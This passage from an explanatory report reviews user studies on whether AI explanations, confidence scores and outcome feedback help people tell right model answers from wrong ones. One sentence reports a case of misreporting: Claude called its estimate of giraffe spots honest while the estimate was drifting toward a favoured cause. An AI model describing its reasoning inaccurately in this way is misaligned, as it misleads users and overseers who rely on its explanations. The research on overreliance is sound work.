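A source helps even though it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. A model could produce an answer from what it learned in training and then find a web page that supports it. The page would be unfaithful as an explanation, but the user could still check the answer against it. If the aim is for people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, evidence about the answer may be more useful than an account of how the model produced it.

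Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured how much people trust wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and an explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on. The explanation was the most common basis, accounting for about 65% of ratings for both right and wrong answers:

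| Basis of the rating | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

When participants relied on the explanation, they trusted right and wrong answers almost equally, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On easy questions, average trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, so explanations were least helpful there.

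Participants only rated their trust and never had to accept or reject an answer, so the study doesn't show how often they would have acted on a wrong one. Before the study began, Fan and colleagues discarded the explanations that scored lowest for apparent trustworthiness, so the explanations people see in ordinary use may be less convincing.

A language model wrote each of these explanations for an answer that the researchers had already chosen, so they can't show how people respond to reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A chain of thought might make users appropriately cautious by revealing hesitation or a change of mind. It might also falsely reassure them, as when Claude called its estimate of giraffe spots honest while the estimate was shifting in favour of the good cause.

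### Confidence scores, feedback and first answers

Explanations also need to be compared with simpler ways of showing people when to rely on a model. Zhang and colleagues' experiment, like the second and third tasks below, comes from outside language processing. People predicted from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000. The model was right on 75% of the selected cases, and people were right on 65% without its help.

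Zhang and colleagues showed some of their 72 participants a confidence score for each case, which told them how often the model was correct on similar people, such as 8 times out of 10. Participants who saw the scores switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores therefore helped people trust the model in the right cases, which is part of what explanations are supposed to do.

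Even so, the scores didn't make the final decisions more accurate. The cases where the model was unsure were also hard for people, so participants who rejected its advice had no better answer of their own. A moderator who knows a dialect that the filter handles badly might benefit more from the same scores.

In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, instead of a confidence score. Like people who had seen neither, they switched to the model's answer about equally often whether the model was confident or not. Nine participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but Bansal and colleagues' much larger study, in which most tasks involved judging reviews, also found that explanations added little benefit beyond that of confidence scores.

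A general statement of accuracy may be less useful than a score for each case. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the hotel-review model was only 50% accurate. These participants still accepted more of its predictions than people who were told nothing about its accuracy, although a model with 50% accuracy would be no better than a coin toss. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times". The moderation website would therefore have to test both whether its figures are right and how moderators interpret them.

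People can also learn from the outcomes of earlier predictions. In two experiments, Ahn and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate and then revised their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that influenced the AI's estimates, either overall or for that couple. Separately, some learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had wanted to meet again.

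This feedback reliably increased the weight that people gave to the AI's advice. Neither kind of explanation did so consistently, though the chart of overall factors had a small, statistically significant effect in one of the two experiments. Feedback also made people's estimates more accurate, but this improvement was statistically significant in only one experiment and was smaller than the increase in trust.

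This seems to be because feedback made people react more extremely. The share of revised estimates that overshot the AI's advice rose from 8.48% to 21.34%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.17% to 6.57%. After the AI did worse than a participant's own first estimate, that participant often went against its advice on the next couple of estimates. Because even a good model is sometimes wrong, feedback on one case at a time can encourage overreaction. A moderator might do better with a summary of the filter's last 100 decisions.

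Explanations can't help people who don't read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had people predict whether university students would drop out. The 283 participants in the analysis made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again. In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to pick the wrong option, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it.

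The hidden instruction always appeared in a case where the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Across the study, they spent about 46% less time on their second choice when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means people are least likely to examine an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

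Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion may itself reduce overreliance. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment on designs that prompt people to think for themselves, for example by having them decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. A company that chose between them by user preference could end up with the less effective one.

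### Which definitions researchers have tested on users

Nearly all of these experiments tested outcome explanations, since participants saw reasons for one prediction at a time. Several also measured plausibility in some form, by asking which explanation was better or how much trust it inspired. They therefore provide much weaker evidence about the definitions meant to support warranted trust.

To test whether faithfulness matters to users, researchers would have to vary only an explanation's faithfulness. Lai and Tan's comparison of real and random heatmaps comes close, because both shaded the same number of words but only one reflected the model's weights. People agreed with the model more often with the real heatmap, but this doesn't show that they rejected more of its mistakes. Sydorova and colleagues' participants were better at picking the stronger system with the deletion method than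 with attention, and the deletion method also did better in a test that added irrelevant facts. However, the methods often produced different kinds of lists, so faithfulness may not explain why participants did better with the deletion method.

Many user studies have tested simulatability, but most measured whether people could predict a model's behavior, not whether they then relied on it appropriately. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which tasks of this kind and real decisions led to different conclusions about explanations. The tasks that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used to compare explanation methods may also lead to different conclusions than real decisions would.

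Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which transparency had little effect on people's willingness to trust a system, whether people could read the model directly or inspect its behaviour. These findings count against the idea that transparency makes people more willing to accept a system, but Rudin's argument doesn't depend on that idea. An experiment to test her argument would have to measure whether judges rejected bad models more often when they could read them.

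These experiments provide the least evidence about process explanations. Ahn and colleagues' chart of overall factors is a process explanation only loosely, because it describes the model's behaviour as a whole. Lai and Tan's heatmap used weights from inside the model, but it showed which words mattered, not how the model combined them. Sydorova and colleagues used attention weights from inside a neural network, but their participants worked in or studied computing. None of these experiments showed laypeople the intermediate steps of a neural network's computation, as an attribution graph does.

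Researchers could test a simplified process explanation without asking anyone to read a graph. They could give two groups of moderators different filters, then truthfully tell one group that an engineer had checked that its filter ignores commas, and tell the other that its filter had failed this check. They could then see whether each group's reliance matched how its filter treated comments with and without commas.
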